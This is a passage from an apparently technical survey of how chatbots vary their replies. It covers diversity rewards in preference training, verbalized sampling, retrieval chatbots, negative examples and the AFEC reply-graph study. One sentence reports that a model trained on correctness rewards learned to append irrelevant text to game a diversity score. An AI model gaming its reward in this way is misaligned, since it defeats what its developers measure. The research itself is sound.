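Prompting for more answers can also lower their quality, depending on the model. When the researchers kept adding names to a list of people to exclude, 71% of the names from Qwen 2.5, a small open model, were not valid for the profession, and it once gave Aristotle as a woman philosopher. Across all models, 22% of the rounds added no new name, mostly because the model repeated somebody on the list. The Qwen models gave fewer invalid names when asked for a different person within one conversation than when given a list of exclusions.

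The gap between 2.9 and 8.2 is a limited measure of what training hides. Asking for "a different person" explicitly requests variety, so some increase is bound to happen. The study has no human comparison, and many people would also name Einstein first if asked for a physicist. Kirsten and colleagues did not test base models, so the gap could have existed before preference training. They also ran the follow-up questions only for names. In a separate test with mathematical proofs, models often gave the same proof ten times, but the researchers did not ask for others.

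Because of this narrowing, users who ask a chatbot the same question get much the same first answer. They can often get other answers by asking again, but a user who does not know that other good answers exist has little reason to try.

### Rewarding quality and diversity together

One remedy is to change what training rewards. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues sample several replies to each request, usually four, and add a reward for how much they differ from one another:

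goal = sum of the replies' rewards + α × log(diversity) − β × (distance from the base model)

Here α is the weight on diversity, and it has a different meaning in the formula for typicality bias. Diversity is measured by turning each reply into an embedding, putting the similarities between all pairs in a square table and taking its determinant, which shrinks as the rows become more alike. For two replies with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². Two close paraphrases with a similarity of 0.9 give 0.19, and two unrelated replies with a similarity of 0.2 give 0.96. If any two replies in a larger set are identical, the determinant is 0.

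A reward for the average distance between replies has the same weakness as the average-similarity measure, since a set of replies made up of two groups of copies can score well. The researchers saw this when they trained a model to recommend a city for a trip. With only a quality reward, the model kept recommending the same city. With the average-distance reward, two cities dominated. The determinant reward produced the most varied recommendations.

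The researchers add 1 to each entry on the table's diagonal before taking the determinant. Otherwise, two identical replies would give the logarithm of 0, which is minus infinity, and make training unstable. They also credit each reply only with the diversity it adds to the others.

The table below shows their results on Dolly, a set of general instructions, with ten replies per instruction. Distinct-4 measures candidate diversity. Quality is a reward model's score, either for one reply or for the best of ten.

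| Training | Distinct-4 | Quality of one reply | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality reward only | 0.64 | 5.65 | 8.39 |
| Joint reward, α = 0.5 | 0.69 | 5.84 | 8.79 |
| Joint reward, α = 1 | 0.69 | 5.92 | 8.73 |
| Joint reward, α = 1.5 | 0.79 | 5.47 | 8.56 |
| Joint reward, α = 2 | 0.82 | 5.42 | 8.69 |
| Reward for spreading probability over more words | 0.75 | 4.71 | 7.70 |

A moderate weight on diversity raised both diversity and quality. Higher weights brought back the trade-off, increasing diversity but lowering the quality of a single reply. The best of ten replies still improved, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a very good one. Rewarding varied word choice lowered quality far more for a similar gain in diversity.

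On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the joint reward raised distinct-4 from 0.32 to 0.42. The score for a single answer was almost unchanged, at 76.8 before and 76.3 after, and the score for the best of ten answers rose from 87.9 to 91.2. The researchers had to use a reward model even for mathematics, because when they rewarded only correct final answers, the language model learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text, which increased diversity without affecting the reward for correctness.

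These results are encouraging but provide little evidence about conversation. The other tasks were summaries and short stories, and the quality scores come from the kind of reward model whose scores the training was meant to raise. People who read a chatbot's replies might notice losses that those scores don't reflect. Fewer studies have tested such training in conversation, although researchers have trained empathic chatbots to vary their approach.

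Later methods try to let developers switch diversity on. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model with special markers that steer it towards different kinds of answer. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model to reach several correct answers on demand, and reports that this preserves diversity during later training on mathematics and code.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which needs no training. The user or program asks the model for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of a single joke. A program can then draw one at random, weighted by the stated probabilities.

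The reasoning is that a model with collapsed diversity gives the most typical response to any prompt. If the prompt asks for one joke, the model gives the same joke almost every time. If it asks for five, the most typical response is a list of five different jokes. The stated probabilities indicate how common each joke should be. They also move the random choice out of the model, which matters because these models can describe a distribution more easily than they can draw from it (*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, 2026). In one example from that paper, a model produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the intended distribution.

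The researchers compared four prompts on creative writing and averaged the results over about ten models. They measured diversity as 100 minus the average similarity in percent, and quality as a score from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model.

| Prompt | Poems: diversity | Poems: quality | Stories: diversity | Stories: quality | Jokes: diversity | Jokes: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 61.9 | 22.2 | 59.3 | 30.0 | 84.0 |
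| Five answers | 18.3 | 61.2 | 29.6 | 56.9 | 58.8 | 82.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 61.0 | 34.7 | 56.5 | 62.5 | 82.8 |
| The same, after step-by-step reasoning | 25.8 | 64.7 | 38.2 | 57.4 | 62.9 | 83.0 |

Diversity rose in every case. When the model listed answers with probabilities, quality fell by about one point for poems and jokes and by almost three for stories. Adding a reasoning step raised quality above that of single answers for poems, but not for stories or jokes.

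Results varied widely between models. On poems, the standard version doubled the diversity of OpenAI's o3 and left its quality at 77.0. Quality fell from 61.1 to 56.5 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 48.7 to 41.5 for Llama 3.1 70B. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's quality rose the most, from 60.6 to 69.7, but it was also the judge. The researchers conclude that more capable models handle the more complicated request better.

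Human raters also found the lists more diverse. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they rated pairs of jokes 1.83 for single answers, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. For poems, the ratings were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. The raters judged only diversity, so the quality results come only from the model judge.

Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling comes from asking for a list, and for jokes almost all of it does. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* reports that the method does about as well as a prompt asking for all the answers, or worse. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the range with 100 answers from the plain prompt, but 87.2% when the prompt also asked for probabilities. The smaller Llama 8B covered 92.4% with the plain prompt and 93.8% with probabilities. Probabilities may still be useful when a program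 has to choose one reply, or when a user asks only for unlikely ones. In tests on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, diversity rose as the prompt lowered the maximum probability allowed.

The success of such prompts suggests that much of the base model's variety survives preference training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimate that verbalized sampling recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity in creative writing. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) instead restores variety by putting some of the base model's layers back into the trained model. On open-ended questions, this method gave the highest diversity of those compared while keeping precision high in three model families. It also worked when combined with verbalized sampling.

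The test closest to ordinary conversation used records of people trying to persuade others to donate to the charity Save the Children. GPT-4.1 played the persuader in 200 test conversations, and other models played the person deciding whether to give. At each turn, the model wrote several candidate replies, and a program picked one either at random or according to the probabilities the model had stated.

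| Method | Distinct-1 | Diversity of meaning within a conversation | Reading level (school grade) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | 0.178 | 0.577 | 5.1 |
| List of replies | 0.234 | 0.641 | 5.4 |
| Verbalized sampling, random choice | 0.269 | 0.664 | 5.2 |
| Verbalized sampling, choice by probability | 0.264 | 0.659 | 5.4 |
| Small model with extra training on these conversations | 0.400 | 0.696 | 3.5 |
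| People | 0.419 | 0.721 | 3.6 |

Verbalized sampling made the replies more varied and brought the simulated donations closer to the real ones. But it closed only about a third of the gap with people on distinct-1, and the language stayed more complex than theirs. A small model did much better after training on 739 of the real conversations. The researchers did not ask people to rate the replies for relevance or fluency, so it is unclear whether a chatbot's users would like them better. In live conversation, the method also requires the model to write several replies for each one the user sees.

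## Why retrieval chatbots vary their wording, and where they repeat or miss

A retrieval chatbot returns a reply that somebody once wrote to a different message. No decoding rule or preference training narrows the wording, so its replies can be nearly as varied as people's. The hard part is finding a stored reply that fits the new context.

### How a system finds a stored reply

One design looks for a stored message similar to the new one and reuses its replies. Ruan, Ling and colleagues (2019), in *Promoting Diversity for End-to-End Conversation Response Generation*, built such a system in five steps:

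1. Represent each word of the context as a vector (a list of numbers that reflects its meaning) and average the vectors, giving rare words more weight.
2. Do the same for every context in the training data.
3. Find the stored contexts whose vectors are most similar to the new one.
4. Collect the replies people gave to those contexts as a candidate pool.
5. Rank the pool with a second model, trained to tell real pairs of contexts and replies from shuffled ones, and output the top reply.

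The other design, the dual encoder, turns the context and each stored reply into separate vectors and scores each reply against the context. The score is usually the dot product, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The program can compute the vectors of all stored replies in advance, so a new context requires only one new vector and a fast search. Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply*, used this design to suggest short answers to emails in a Google product. Their system took about 1% of the time needed by the previous one, a generative model.

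Comparing vectors is useful because a good reply may share no words with the message. *A Linguistic Study on Relevance Modeling in Information Retrieval* (2021) gives the example of someone who complains about becoming short-sighted at an "old" age. Relevant replies include "Really?" and a wish for a pair of glasses as a gift, but a search for matching words would find neither. *Do the Findings of Document and Passage Retrieval Generalize to the Retrieval* (2023) lists this vocabulary mismatch as a limitation of word-based methods.

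### Why the replies vary but may not fit

In the earlier example, ten of 100 people answered "What are you doing?" with "Nothing" and the other 90 each said something different. A retrieval chatbot that finds this message and picks one of its 100 replies at random will give a specific answer 90% of the time, even without a method for promoting diversity.

The details that make a stored reply specific can also make it wrong. "I'm painting the fence" is a poor answer from a chatbot that just said it was at the office. *Mix-and-Match* (Pandey, Contractor and Joshi, 2022) includes a real case from customer support on Twitter, in which a passenger complained about paying an airline for early boarding and still getting a poor position, and one system retrieved an apology about an incorrect car-hire booking.

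A 2019 competition, the seventh Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC7), measured both effects. Ruan and colleagues built their system for this challenge, which supplied about 1.9 million training examples from Reddit. The organisers' three baselines were a system that always answered "I don't know what you mean", one that returned a random human reply from the training data, and a generative model with greedy decoding. Three crowd workers rated each reply from 1 to 5 for relevance and for interest.

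| System | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Ent-4 | Relevance | Interest | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same reply every time | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.61 | 2.60 | 2.32 | 2.46 |
| Random human reply | 0.160 | 0.647 | 10.47 | 2.32 | 2.35 | 2.34 |
| Generative model | 0.014 | 0.048 | 5.96 | 2.91 | 2.68 | 2.80 |
| Retrieval system | 0.108 | 0.449 | 10.06 | 2.82 | 2.57 | 2.70 |
| Actual human reply | 0.167 | 0.670 | 10.45 | 3.61 | 3.49 | 3.55 |

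The random baseline nearly matched people on every measure of diversity, because a random sample of human replies contains much the same mix of words as any other. But it had the lowest overall rating, below a program that always gave the same reply. The baseline drew from the whole training set, so its low rating is weak evidence of how well random selection would work among replies that already suit the context.

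The retrieval system's distinct-2 score was nine times the generative model's, but raters slightly preferred the generative model. The 95% ranges of their overall scores do not overlap, so the difference in ratings is probably real. Raters scored one reply at a time, so they could not see how often the generative model repeated itself across contexts.

Ruan and colleagues suggest that their system did worse because it was less flexible than generative models and ignored the factual texts the organisers supplied with each conversation. The generative baseline ignored those texts too, so ignoring them cannot explain why it did better. A more likely reason is that it could write a reply for the exact context.

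### The effect of negative examples

A dual encoder learns by comparing a context's real reply with wrong replies, called negative examples. The choice of negative examples determines whether the system favours popular replies or avoids them.

Suppose that the scorer sees a context c and several replies. One is the real reply, and the rest are random draws from all the replies in the training data, so a common reply turns up often. The scorer gives each reply r a score s(c, r), which it converts into a probability of being the real one:

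e^s(c, r) / (sum of e^s(c, r′) over all the replies r′ shown)

By Bayes' theorem, the true chance that a given reply is the real one is proportional to p(r | c), its probability as an answer to this context, times the general probabilities of all the other replies. Dividing by the general probabilities of the whole set, which changes nothing in the comparison, leaves p(r | c) / p(r). The scorer's probabilities are therefore correct when

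s(c, r) = log p(r | c) − log p(r) + a term that depends only on c

The last term does not affect the ranking. The remaining terms are the mutual information score with λ at 1, so the scorer learns the full penalty for popularity without anyone adding one. In the earlier example, this scorer would rank the specific reply above the stock one, by 20 to 2.5.

The penalty comes entirely from how often each reply serves as a negative. If q(r) is the probability of drawing r as a negative, the same argument gives a score of log p(r | c) − log q(r). If developers drew every distinct reply equally often, q(r) would be the same for all replies, so the score would rank them by likelihood and the stock reply would rank first. Real scorers only approximate these formulas, because a dot product of two short vectors cannot represent every relationship between contexts and replies.

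Henderson and colleagues used the other replies in each training batch as negatives, and their system tended to suggest long, overly specific answers. To "Did you manage to print the document?" it offered "It's printed", "I have printed it" and "Yes, all done". They then added a term α × log p(r) to each reply's score, where p(r) is the reply's probability as estimated by a language model, and the suggestions became "Yes, I did", "Yes, it's done" and "No, I didn't". This change raised the click rate on suggestions from 67% to 88% of the old system's rate.

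Adding the bonus turns the score into log p(r | c) − (1 − α) log p(r), so raising α has the same effect as lowering λ. In the example, the stock reply overtakes the specific one when α exceeds about 0.56. The clicks are not evidence that chatbots should also favour popular replies, because email users want short answers that are safe to send, while raters of open-domain chat reward replies that are specific to the context.

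The customer-service chatbot in *Building a Production Model for Retrieval-Based Chatbots* (2019) trains in a similar way. It draws its negatives in proportion to how often agents sent each reply, which should produce the same penalty. In recommender systems, the standard adjustment for this penalty is the logQ correction. *Correcting the LogQ Correction* (2025) proposes a more accurate version for negatives from the same batch.

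Another drawback of random negatives is that most concern a different topic, so a system can reject them without learning to choose between two replies on the right topic. Hedayatnia, Jin and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Systematic Evaluation of Response Selection for Open Domain Dialogue*, using conversations between Amazon's Alexa and its users. Several programs had proposed about five replies per turn, and annotators had marked each one as appropriate or not. The researchers trained the same ranking model with different negatives and checked how often its top choice was appropriate.

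| Negative examples in training | Top choice appropriate |
|---|---|
| Random replies from other conversations | 48.8% |
| Half from other conversations, half from the same one | 50.6% |
| Good replies with some words replaced | 53.2% |
| Replies similar in meaning to the good one | 53.3% |
| Proposed replies that annotators had rejected | 62.8% |
| The same, with every approved reply as a good example | 65.9% |

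About a third of the proposed replies were appropriate, so training on random negatives gave only a moderate gain over chance. Training on rejected replies probably worked better partly because the same programs wrote the test replies, so the model could learn their typical mistakes.

Training on replies that people rejected also weakens the penalty for popularity. The model learns to estimate whether people would find a reply appropriate, regardless of how common the reply is, p(r). Annotators checked that each reply was relevant and did not contradict the system's earlier turns, so a dull reply could easily pass. Hedayatnia and colleagues measured how well the model ranked the replies but not how varied its choices were.

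Training on automatically chosen hard negatives can penalise acceptable replies. *Sparse and Dense Approaches for the Full-rank Retrieval of Responses for Dialogues* (2022) looks for negatives that sound like natural replies but are not relevant. One negative, generated with DialoGPT, was "I had the same problem", which would be a reasonable, if generic, answer to many requests for technical help.

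### Hubs and near-duplicates

Even a large collection of human replies adds little variety if the search keeps returning the same few. In searches that compare vectors, some stored items, called hubs, are among the nearest to a great many queries. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) counted how often several systems returned each video in a collection in answer to written descriptions. A small number came up extremely often, and others never did. According to *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025), researchers have found hubs in many kinds of data, including vectors for words and texts, and most have tried to remove them with little attention to whether they always do harm.

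Much less is known about hubs in reply retrieval. Pandey and colleagues describe how they could arise. A generic reply is valid after many contexts, and training moves each context's vector towards it, even if the contexts are unrelated. Random negatives counteract this, because a common reply is also often drawn as a negative, and training then moves it away from the contexts it is paired with.

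The formula for random negatives suggests that a generic reply would still score highest when the collection has no specific reply that fits. A generic reply that is equally likely after any message has a ratio of 1, and so a score of 0 before the term for the context is added. A specific reply that suits the context scores above 0, and one about another subject scores far below. Hubs of this kind would therefore appear mostly where the collection has gaps, and there a generic reply is better than an irrelevant one.

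The DSTC7 results contain indirect evidence of repetition in the retrieval system's replies. If no four-word sequence had occurred twice, Ent-4 would have been about 10.5 for the random baseline and 10.7 for the retrieval system, whose replies were longer. The baseline scored 10.47, almost the maximum, but the retrieval system scored only 10.06. Returning the same stored reply to several contexts could explain the lower score, as could boilerplate shared by many long Reddit posts, but the two can't be distinguished from the published scores.

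Retrieval can also reduce candidate diversity. A dual encoder gives each context a single vector, so training moves all the good replies to that context towards the same point. Pandey and colleagues instead represent each context and reply as several clouds of points. Their method compares each cloud of the reply with the nearest cloud of the context, so two very different replies can both match the same context.

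On the Twitter data, their system ranked the real reply among the top ten of about 5,000 in 40.5% of cases, compared with 29.6% for a single-vector system. The average distance between the replies it returned for one context was also larger (2.60 against 1.76). In this case, a better representation of the context improved both relevance and diversity.

Three people also compared the new system's top four replies with those of ColBERT, an existing system that keeps a vector for every word. They judged the new system's first reply more relevant in 40% of comparisons and ColBERT's in 17%, with the rest tied. They judged the new system's set of replies more diverse in 58% of comparisons, but this result rests on only 90 judgements and could be due to chance. All the data came from customer and technical support, where conversations cover a narrower range than open-domain chat.

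Another remedy is to remove similar replies after the search. Google's original system, described in *Smart Reply* (2016), groups stored replies by purpose and never shows two from one group. If its three suggestions include a yes but no clear no, it replaces the third with a negative reply. *End-to-End Autoregressive Retrieval via Bootstrapping for Smart Reply Systems* (2023) reports that enlarging the shortlist from 15 replies to 100, and the number of simulated user replies from 25 to 100, made the suggestions more relevant but less diverse. The researchers then lowered each reply's score according to its similarity to those already chosen.

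### Retrieval against generation

Roller and colleagues compared retrieval and generation. Their retrieval model represents the context with 64 vectors instead of one. A third system, retrieve and refine, adds the retrieved reply to the context, and a generative model then writes the final reply. They expected this to help because human-written sentences tend to be livelier than a generative model's most likely output.

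Without special training, the generative model learns to ignore the retrieved reply, which often has little to do with the real one. The researchers therefore replaced the retrieved reply with the real one in a set share of the training examples, which taught the model to copy from the text it was given. If that share is too high, the model copies whatever it receives and behaves like a plain retrieval chatbot.

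Crowd workers chose the speaker they would rather talk to, as in the experiments on reply length. In the first test, each system talked to itself, and the generative models used ordinary beam search. In the second, people talked to the systems, and the generative models' replies had to be at least 20 tokens long.

| Comparison | Self-chat, no minimum length | Chats with people, minimum length |
|---|---|---|
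| Retrieval against generation | 67% to 33% | 29% to 71% |
| Retrieve and refine against generation | 60% to 40% | 56% to 44% |
| Retrieval against retrieve and refine | 60% to 40% | 30% to 70% |

The order reversed once the generated replies were longer. Two things changed between the tests, but a further experiment suggests that length was the cause. When Roller and colleagues removed the minimum reply length from both systems in chats with people, retrieve and refine again did significantly better than generation alone. With the minimum in place, its small lead was not significant.

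The retrieved replies seem to have helped mainly by supplying detail that beam search left out. A simple rule about length had the same effect. Retrieval did not help a larger generative model, which won 75% of comparisons with Meena without it and 70% with it. But the conversations were short, so the test could not measure any extra variety that retrieval might add over longer use.

### Retrieved conversations as examples for a language model

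Recent systems often show a generative model several retrieved exchanges as examples instead of one reply to copy. *PRCCF* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for emotional support. A dual encoder searches conversations between people in distress and human supporters for exchanges where the person's problem, background and manner resemble the user's. The system puts the five best examples before the context, and a small generative model writes the reply. A separate component adds common-sense inferences about the user's feelings.

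The new system scored 0.062 on distinct-1 and 0.312 on distinct-2, compared with 0.033 and 0.209 for an older system built on the same small model. Its replies also overlapped more with the human supporters' replies, with a BLEU-2 score of 10.71 compared with 6.18. Human judges preferred the new system to an earlier retrieval-based one by 57% to 37%.

These results do not show that retrieval caused the gain in diversity, because Luo and colleagues did not report distinct-n for the version without examples. Removing the examples did lower BLEU-2 to 6.95. The scores of the other systems come from earlier papers, whose settings may differ. PAL, which uses the person's background mainly during decoding, had already reached 0.303 on distinct-2. Using more than five examples brought no improvement and lowered some scores, which Luo and colleagues attribute to less relevant examples.

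In one of Luo and colleagues' sample conversations, a man fears losing his job and being unable to afford his home. The system answers that the year has been very bad for everyone and asks whether he wants "to see other choices". They present this as effective support, but the reply may not be specific enough, since it would also fit many of the other conversations.

Retrieved text can also make replies less coherent. Zhang and Traum (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, retested LAPDOG, a chatbot that retrieves short stories to add to a brief description of the character it plays. They found that the original program had dropped some conversation turns and assigned others to the wrong speaker, so they retrained the system on complete conversations. Two people then rated its replies 2.45 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.83 for the same model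 without stories and 3.85 for the human replies. The difference between the two models was not significant, and the test covered only 20 conversations.

Zhang and Traum give examples of retrieved stories that match in topic but contradict the character. For a third grader who loves Disney World, the program retrieved a story about an adult who works there. They propose filtering out such contradictions before the model writes its reply.

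Some systems retrieve text to increase variety. *DIVERGE* (2026) does this for open-ended questions and reports the best balance of diversity and quality among the methods it compares, though it retrieves documents, not conversations. *A Harness for Synthesizing Diverse Naturalistic Full-Duplex Conversations* (2026) has a language model write many artificial conversations and shows it a varied selection of its earlier ones. Without this selection, the model has no record of what it has written and tends to reuse familiar topics. The system keeps one selection based on the timing and order of turns and another based on meaning, so a new conversation that only rephrases an old one counts as a repeat.

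## Random choice against highest-degree choice in a reply graph

A retrieval chatbot that finds a stored message like the user's often has several human replies to choose from. It could pick one at random, or it could take the reply that people have given to the most other messages. *AFEC* (Xie, Li and Pu, 2022) compares both rules on a reply graph, a network that links groups of similar messages to groups of similar replies. The degree of a reply group is the number of message groups it links to. Raters scored random choice slightly higher than highest-degree choice on both quality and diversity, but the gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

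### Building the graph

The researchers collected posts from r/CasualConversation, a Reddit forum for everyday chat, covering 2016 to 2021. They treated each post as a message and each comment directly under it as a reply, which gave 387,594 messages and about 1.9 million replies. They then turned these into a graph:

1. They discarded empty or deleted texts, texts with links or mentions of Reddit, and texts made up largely of symbols.
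2. A summarising program cut each long text to one sentence.
3. They kept a post only if the main word of its sentence was a verb, so that it made a statement and did not just name a topic. They tried the title first, then the body.
4. They added conversations from EmpatheticDialogues, in which crowd workers talk about emotional situations. The total came to 152,680 messages and 838,785 replies.
5. They turned each text into an embedding and grouped messages whose similarity was above 0.85 and replies whose similarity was above 0.80.
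6. They linked a message group to a reply group if any reply in one had answered any message in the other.

The finished graph has 134,061 message groups and 666,587 reply groups. Grouping reduced the number of messages by only 18,619, so at most 18,619 groups hold two or more messages, and at least 86% hold just one. Most of the graph is therefore single posts with their own comments. The second step may also have damaged some replies, since a sentence taken from a long comment does not always make sense alone.

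### The chatbot and its four rules

The chatbot, AFEC-Talk, needs no training of its own. It turns the user's message into an embedding, finds the message group with the most similar one, and takes the replies linked to that group as its candidate pool. Xie and colleagues gave it four rules for choosing from the pool:

- Random choice picks any candidate with equal probability.
- Highest-degree choice picks the candidate with the most links to message groups.
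- The same-emotion rule picks a reply whose emotion or intent matches the user's message or is similar to it. If there is none, it picks at random.
- The empathetic-intent rule picks a reply that agrees, acknowledges, encourages, consoles, sympathises, suggests, asks a question or wishes the person well.

If several candidates satisfy a rule equally well, the chatbot picks one at random. The last two rules use labels from a classifier that the researchers trained on about 14,000 dialogues to recognise 32 emotions, the eight intents above and a neutral category.

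All four rules choose from the same pool, so if the nearest stored message is a poor match for the user's, every candidate may be unsuitable whichever rule is used.

### Degree as a measure of popularity

A reply with a high degree has followed many different messages, which is close to the definition of a generic reply. Suppose that a user writes "I finally paid off my loan" and that the nearest message group links to four replies:

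| Candidate reply | Degree | Chance under random choice | Rank by degree | Rank by mutual information score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Congratulations!" | 400 | 25% | 1 | 4 |
| "That must feel great" | 60 | 25% | 2 | 3 |
| "What will you do with the extra money?" | 3 | 25% | 3 | 2 |
| "I framed my last loan statement" | 1 | 25% | 4 | 1 |

The last column is based on the mutual information score, which rewards a reply for being likely in this context and penalises it for being likely in general. Each reply has followed this message once, so all four have the same estimated likelihood here, and only the penalty differs. If degree stands in for general probability, the score ranks the replies in the reverse order of highest-degree choice.

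A reply's degree can differ from its general probability. "Happy birthday!" may be very common in the data, but nearly all its uses follow one kind of message. If the graph put those messages into a few groups, the reply would have a low degree despite its high frequency. In this respect, degree is closer to the entropy that Csaky and colleagues used to filter training data, and highest-degree choice prefers the kind of reply they removed.

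Popular replies are still a reasonable choice because they can work even when the nearest stored message is a poor match. If a user has paid off a student loan and the nearest stored message is about a car loan, "What car did you buy?" would confuse them, but "Congratulations!" would still work. So highest-degree choice should give fewer bad replies than random choice, but also fewer very good ones.

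### Automatic scores

Xie and colleagues set aside about a tenth of the data for testing, 15,212 messages with 82,284 human replies. They compared the four rules with five generative chatbots, including a small, 90-million-parameter version of BlenderBot, which Roller and colleagues built at Facebook, and MEED2, an earlier system by Xie and Pu that chooses an emotion or intent before it writes a reply.

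| System | BLEU-2 | BLEU-4 | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Distinct-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | .0475 | .0223 | .0702 | .4527 | .7915 |
| Highest-degree choice | .0528 | .0181 | .0703 | .4286 | .7363 |
| Same emotion | .0464 | .0223 | .0696 | .4433 | .7695 |
| Empathetic intent | .0481 | .0204 | .0703 | .4381 | .7592 |
| BlenderBot | .0383 | .0022 | .0151 | .0873 | .1778 |
| MEED2 | .0300 | .0025 | .0141 | .0681 | .1314 |

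The choice of rule mattered much less for diversity than the choice between retrieval and generation. Random choice scored five times as high as BlenderBot on distinct-2, but only about 6% higher than highest-degree choice. The other three generative chatbots, MoEL, MIME and CEM, scored below .01. The researchers do not report reply length, which affects distinct-n, but a difference in length is unlikely to explain a fivefold gap.

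BLEU measures overlap with the human replies. Highest-degree choice scores higher on BLEU-2, which counts single words and word pairs, while random choice scores higher on BLEU-4, which also counts sequences of three and four words. Stock phrases could explain both results. They are more likely to share a word pair with some human reply, but many, such as "Congratulations!", are too short to contain a four-word sequence.

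All four rules also scored unusually high on BLEU-4. Random choice's BLEU-4 score was almost half its BLEU-2 score, while for BlenderBot and MEED2 it was less than a tenth. This would happen if a small share of the retrieved replies matched a test reply word for word, perhaps because people had posted nearly the same message twice. If so, BLEU-4 partly measures duplication in the data.

### Human ratings

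For the human evaluation, the researchers drew 200 dialogues from the test set and hired eight workers through Upwork, a freelancing site. Each worker rated 25 dialogues, in batches of five. For each dialogue, they sorted the replies of six systems into good, okay and bad, according to whether the replies were coherent and emotionally appropriate. The quality score counts a good reply as 2, an okay reply as 1 and a bad one as 0. After each batch, the worker also rated how diverse each system's five replies were, from 1 to 5.

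| System | Good | Okay | Bad | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEED2 | 44.0% | 28.0% | 28.0% | 1.160 | 2.850 |
| BlenderBot | 40.0% | 16.5% | 43.5% | 0.965 | 3.075 |
| Random choice | 32.0% | 21.5% | 46.5% | 0.855 | 3.550 |
| Highest-degree choice | 27.0% | 25.5% | 47.5% | 0.795 | 3.400 |
| CEM | 19.5% | 24.0% | 56.5% | 0.630 | 2.500 |
| MIME | 11.5% | 16.5% | 72.0% | 0.395 | 2.125 |

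Xie and colleagues write that random choice performs better than highest-degree choice, but they give no significance test. The shares in the table are enough to make one. The variance of the ratings is the average of their squares minus the square of their average:

random choice: 4 × 0.32 + 1 × 0.215 − 0.855² = 0.764

highest-degree choice: 4 × 0.27 + 1 × 0.255 − 0.795² = 0.703

With 200 ratings per rule, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √((0.764 + 0.703) / 200), or 0.086. The quality gap of 0.06 is 0.7 standard errors, and gaps of that size are common when two systems are equally good. By the same calculation, BlenderBot scores 1.2 standard errors above random choice, which could also be chance, and MEED2 scores 3.6 above it, which is almost certainly not chance.

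This test treats the ratings as independent, although the workers rated both rules on the same dialogues. A test on the differences within each dialogue would be more sensitive, but it requires the individual ratings. In that test, the gap would reach two standard errors only if the ratings for the two rules had a correlation of about 0.88. If the ratings were independent, reaching two standard errors would take about 1,600 ratings per rule.

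The diversity scores are less precise because there was only one rating per batch, or 40 per system. If those ratings had a standard deviation of about 1, the 0.15 gap between the two rules would also be about 0.7 standard errors. Random choice's lead would be about 2.1 standard errors over BlenderBot and about 3.1 over MEED2. The evidence that retrieval gave more varied replies than the generative chatbots is therefore much stronger than the evidence that one rule gave more varied replies than the other.

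Highest-degree choice gave slightly fewer good replies and slightly more okay ones than random choice, as one would expect from a rule that favours generic replies. But it did not give fewer bad ones (47.5% against 46.5%), so there is no sign that popular replies were safer, though the sample is too small to rule out a benefit of a few percentage points. If anything, the instructions should have favoured highest-degree choice, because they did not ask for specific or interesting replies. Since nearly half the replies were bad under either rule, poor matches between the user's message and the stored one may have done more harm than the choice of reply.

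The workers rated MEED2 highest, and the researchers noticed that it often asked questions, which the workers liked. Asking a question seems attentive and invites the other person to go on. Questioning is also one of the eight intents in the empathetic-intent rule, but the workers did not rate that rule, so it is unclear whether retrieved questions would do as well. The workers judged only one reply to each message, so the ratings cannot show how people would react to a chatbot that kept asking questions.

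### Ties between candidates

The differences may be small partly because the two rules often make the same kind of choice. The graph has 838,785 replies in 666,587 groups, or 1.26 per group. At most 172,198 groups can hold more than one reply, so at least 74% hold exactly one. A reply given only once links to one message group, so its degree is 1. If every candidate in a pool has a degree of 1, they tie and highest-degree choice becomes random choice.

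How often this happens depends on how the repeated replies are spread, which the totals do not show. These replies could form 172,198 groups of two. An average pool of about six replies would then contain two or three with a degree of 2, and the rule would pick one of those at random. A reply given twice is hardly more generic than one given once, so the result would be close to random choice.

At the other extreme, the repeated replies could all belong to a few huge groups of stock phrases. About a fifth of all replies would then be stock phrases, and about three in four pools of six would contain at least one. Highest-degree choice would keep returning those phrases, and workers who read five replies together would probably have noticed. They rated the rule's diversity at 3.40, close to the 3.55 for random choice, so the graph is probably nearer the first case. This is an inference from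 the totals, and counting the ties in the graph would confirm or refute it.

If most candidates have a degree of 1, random choice is also close to the opposite rule, picking the lowest-degree reply. The study did not test that rule, which is the reply-graph version of the mutual information score. Jiang and colleagues found that penalizing common replies raises the risk of grammatical errors in generated text, but people wrote all the candidates in a reply graph.

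The study also did not measure candidate diversity, the variety among replies to the same message, which random choice should improve most. If a user sends the same message twice, random choice from a pool of six gives a different reply five times out of six, but highest-degree choice gives the same reply again unless there is a tie. Distinct-n used one reply to each test message, and the workers judged diversity across five different dialogues, so both measured only test-set diversity.

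### Popularity in a wider pool

Popularity is much more useful when the pool has not already been narrowed to suit the message. *Smart Reply* compares three ways of ranking an entire collection of common email replies by how often the reply a person actually wrote was among the top ten. This happened for 0.056% of emails when the order was random, 32.1% when the most frequent replies came first, and 48.3% with Google's trained model. Ranking by frequency did about two thirds as well as the model, even though it ignores the email.

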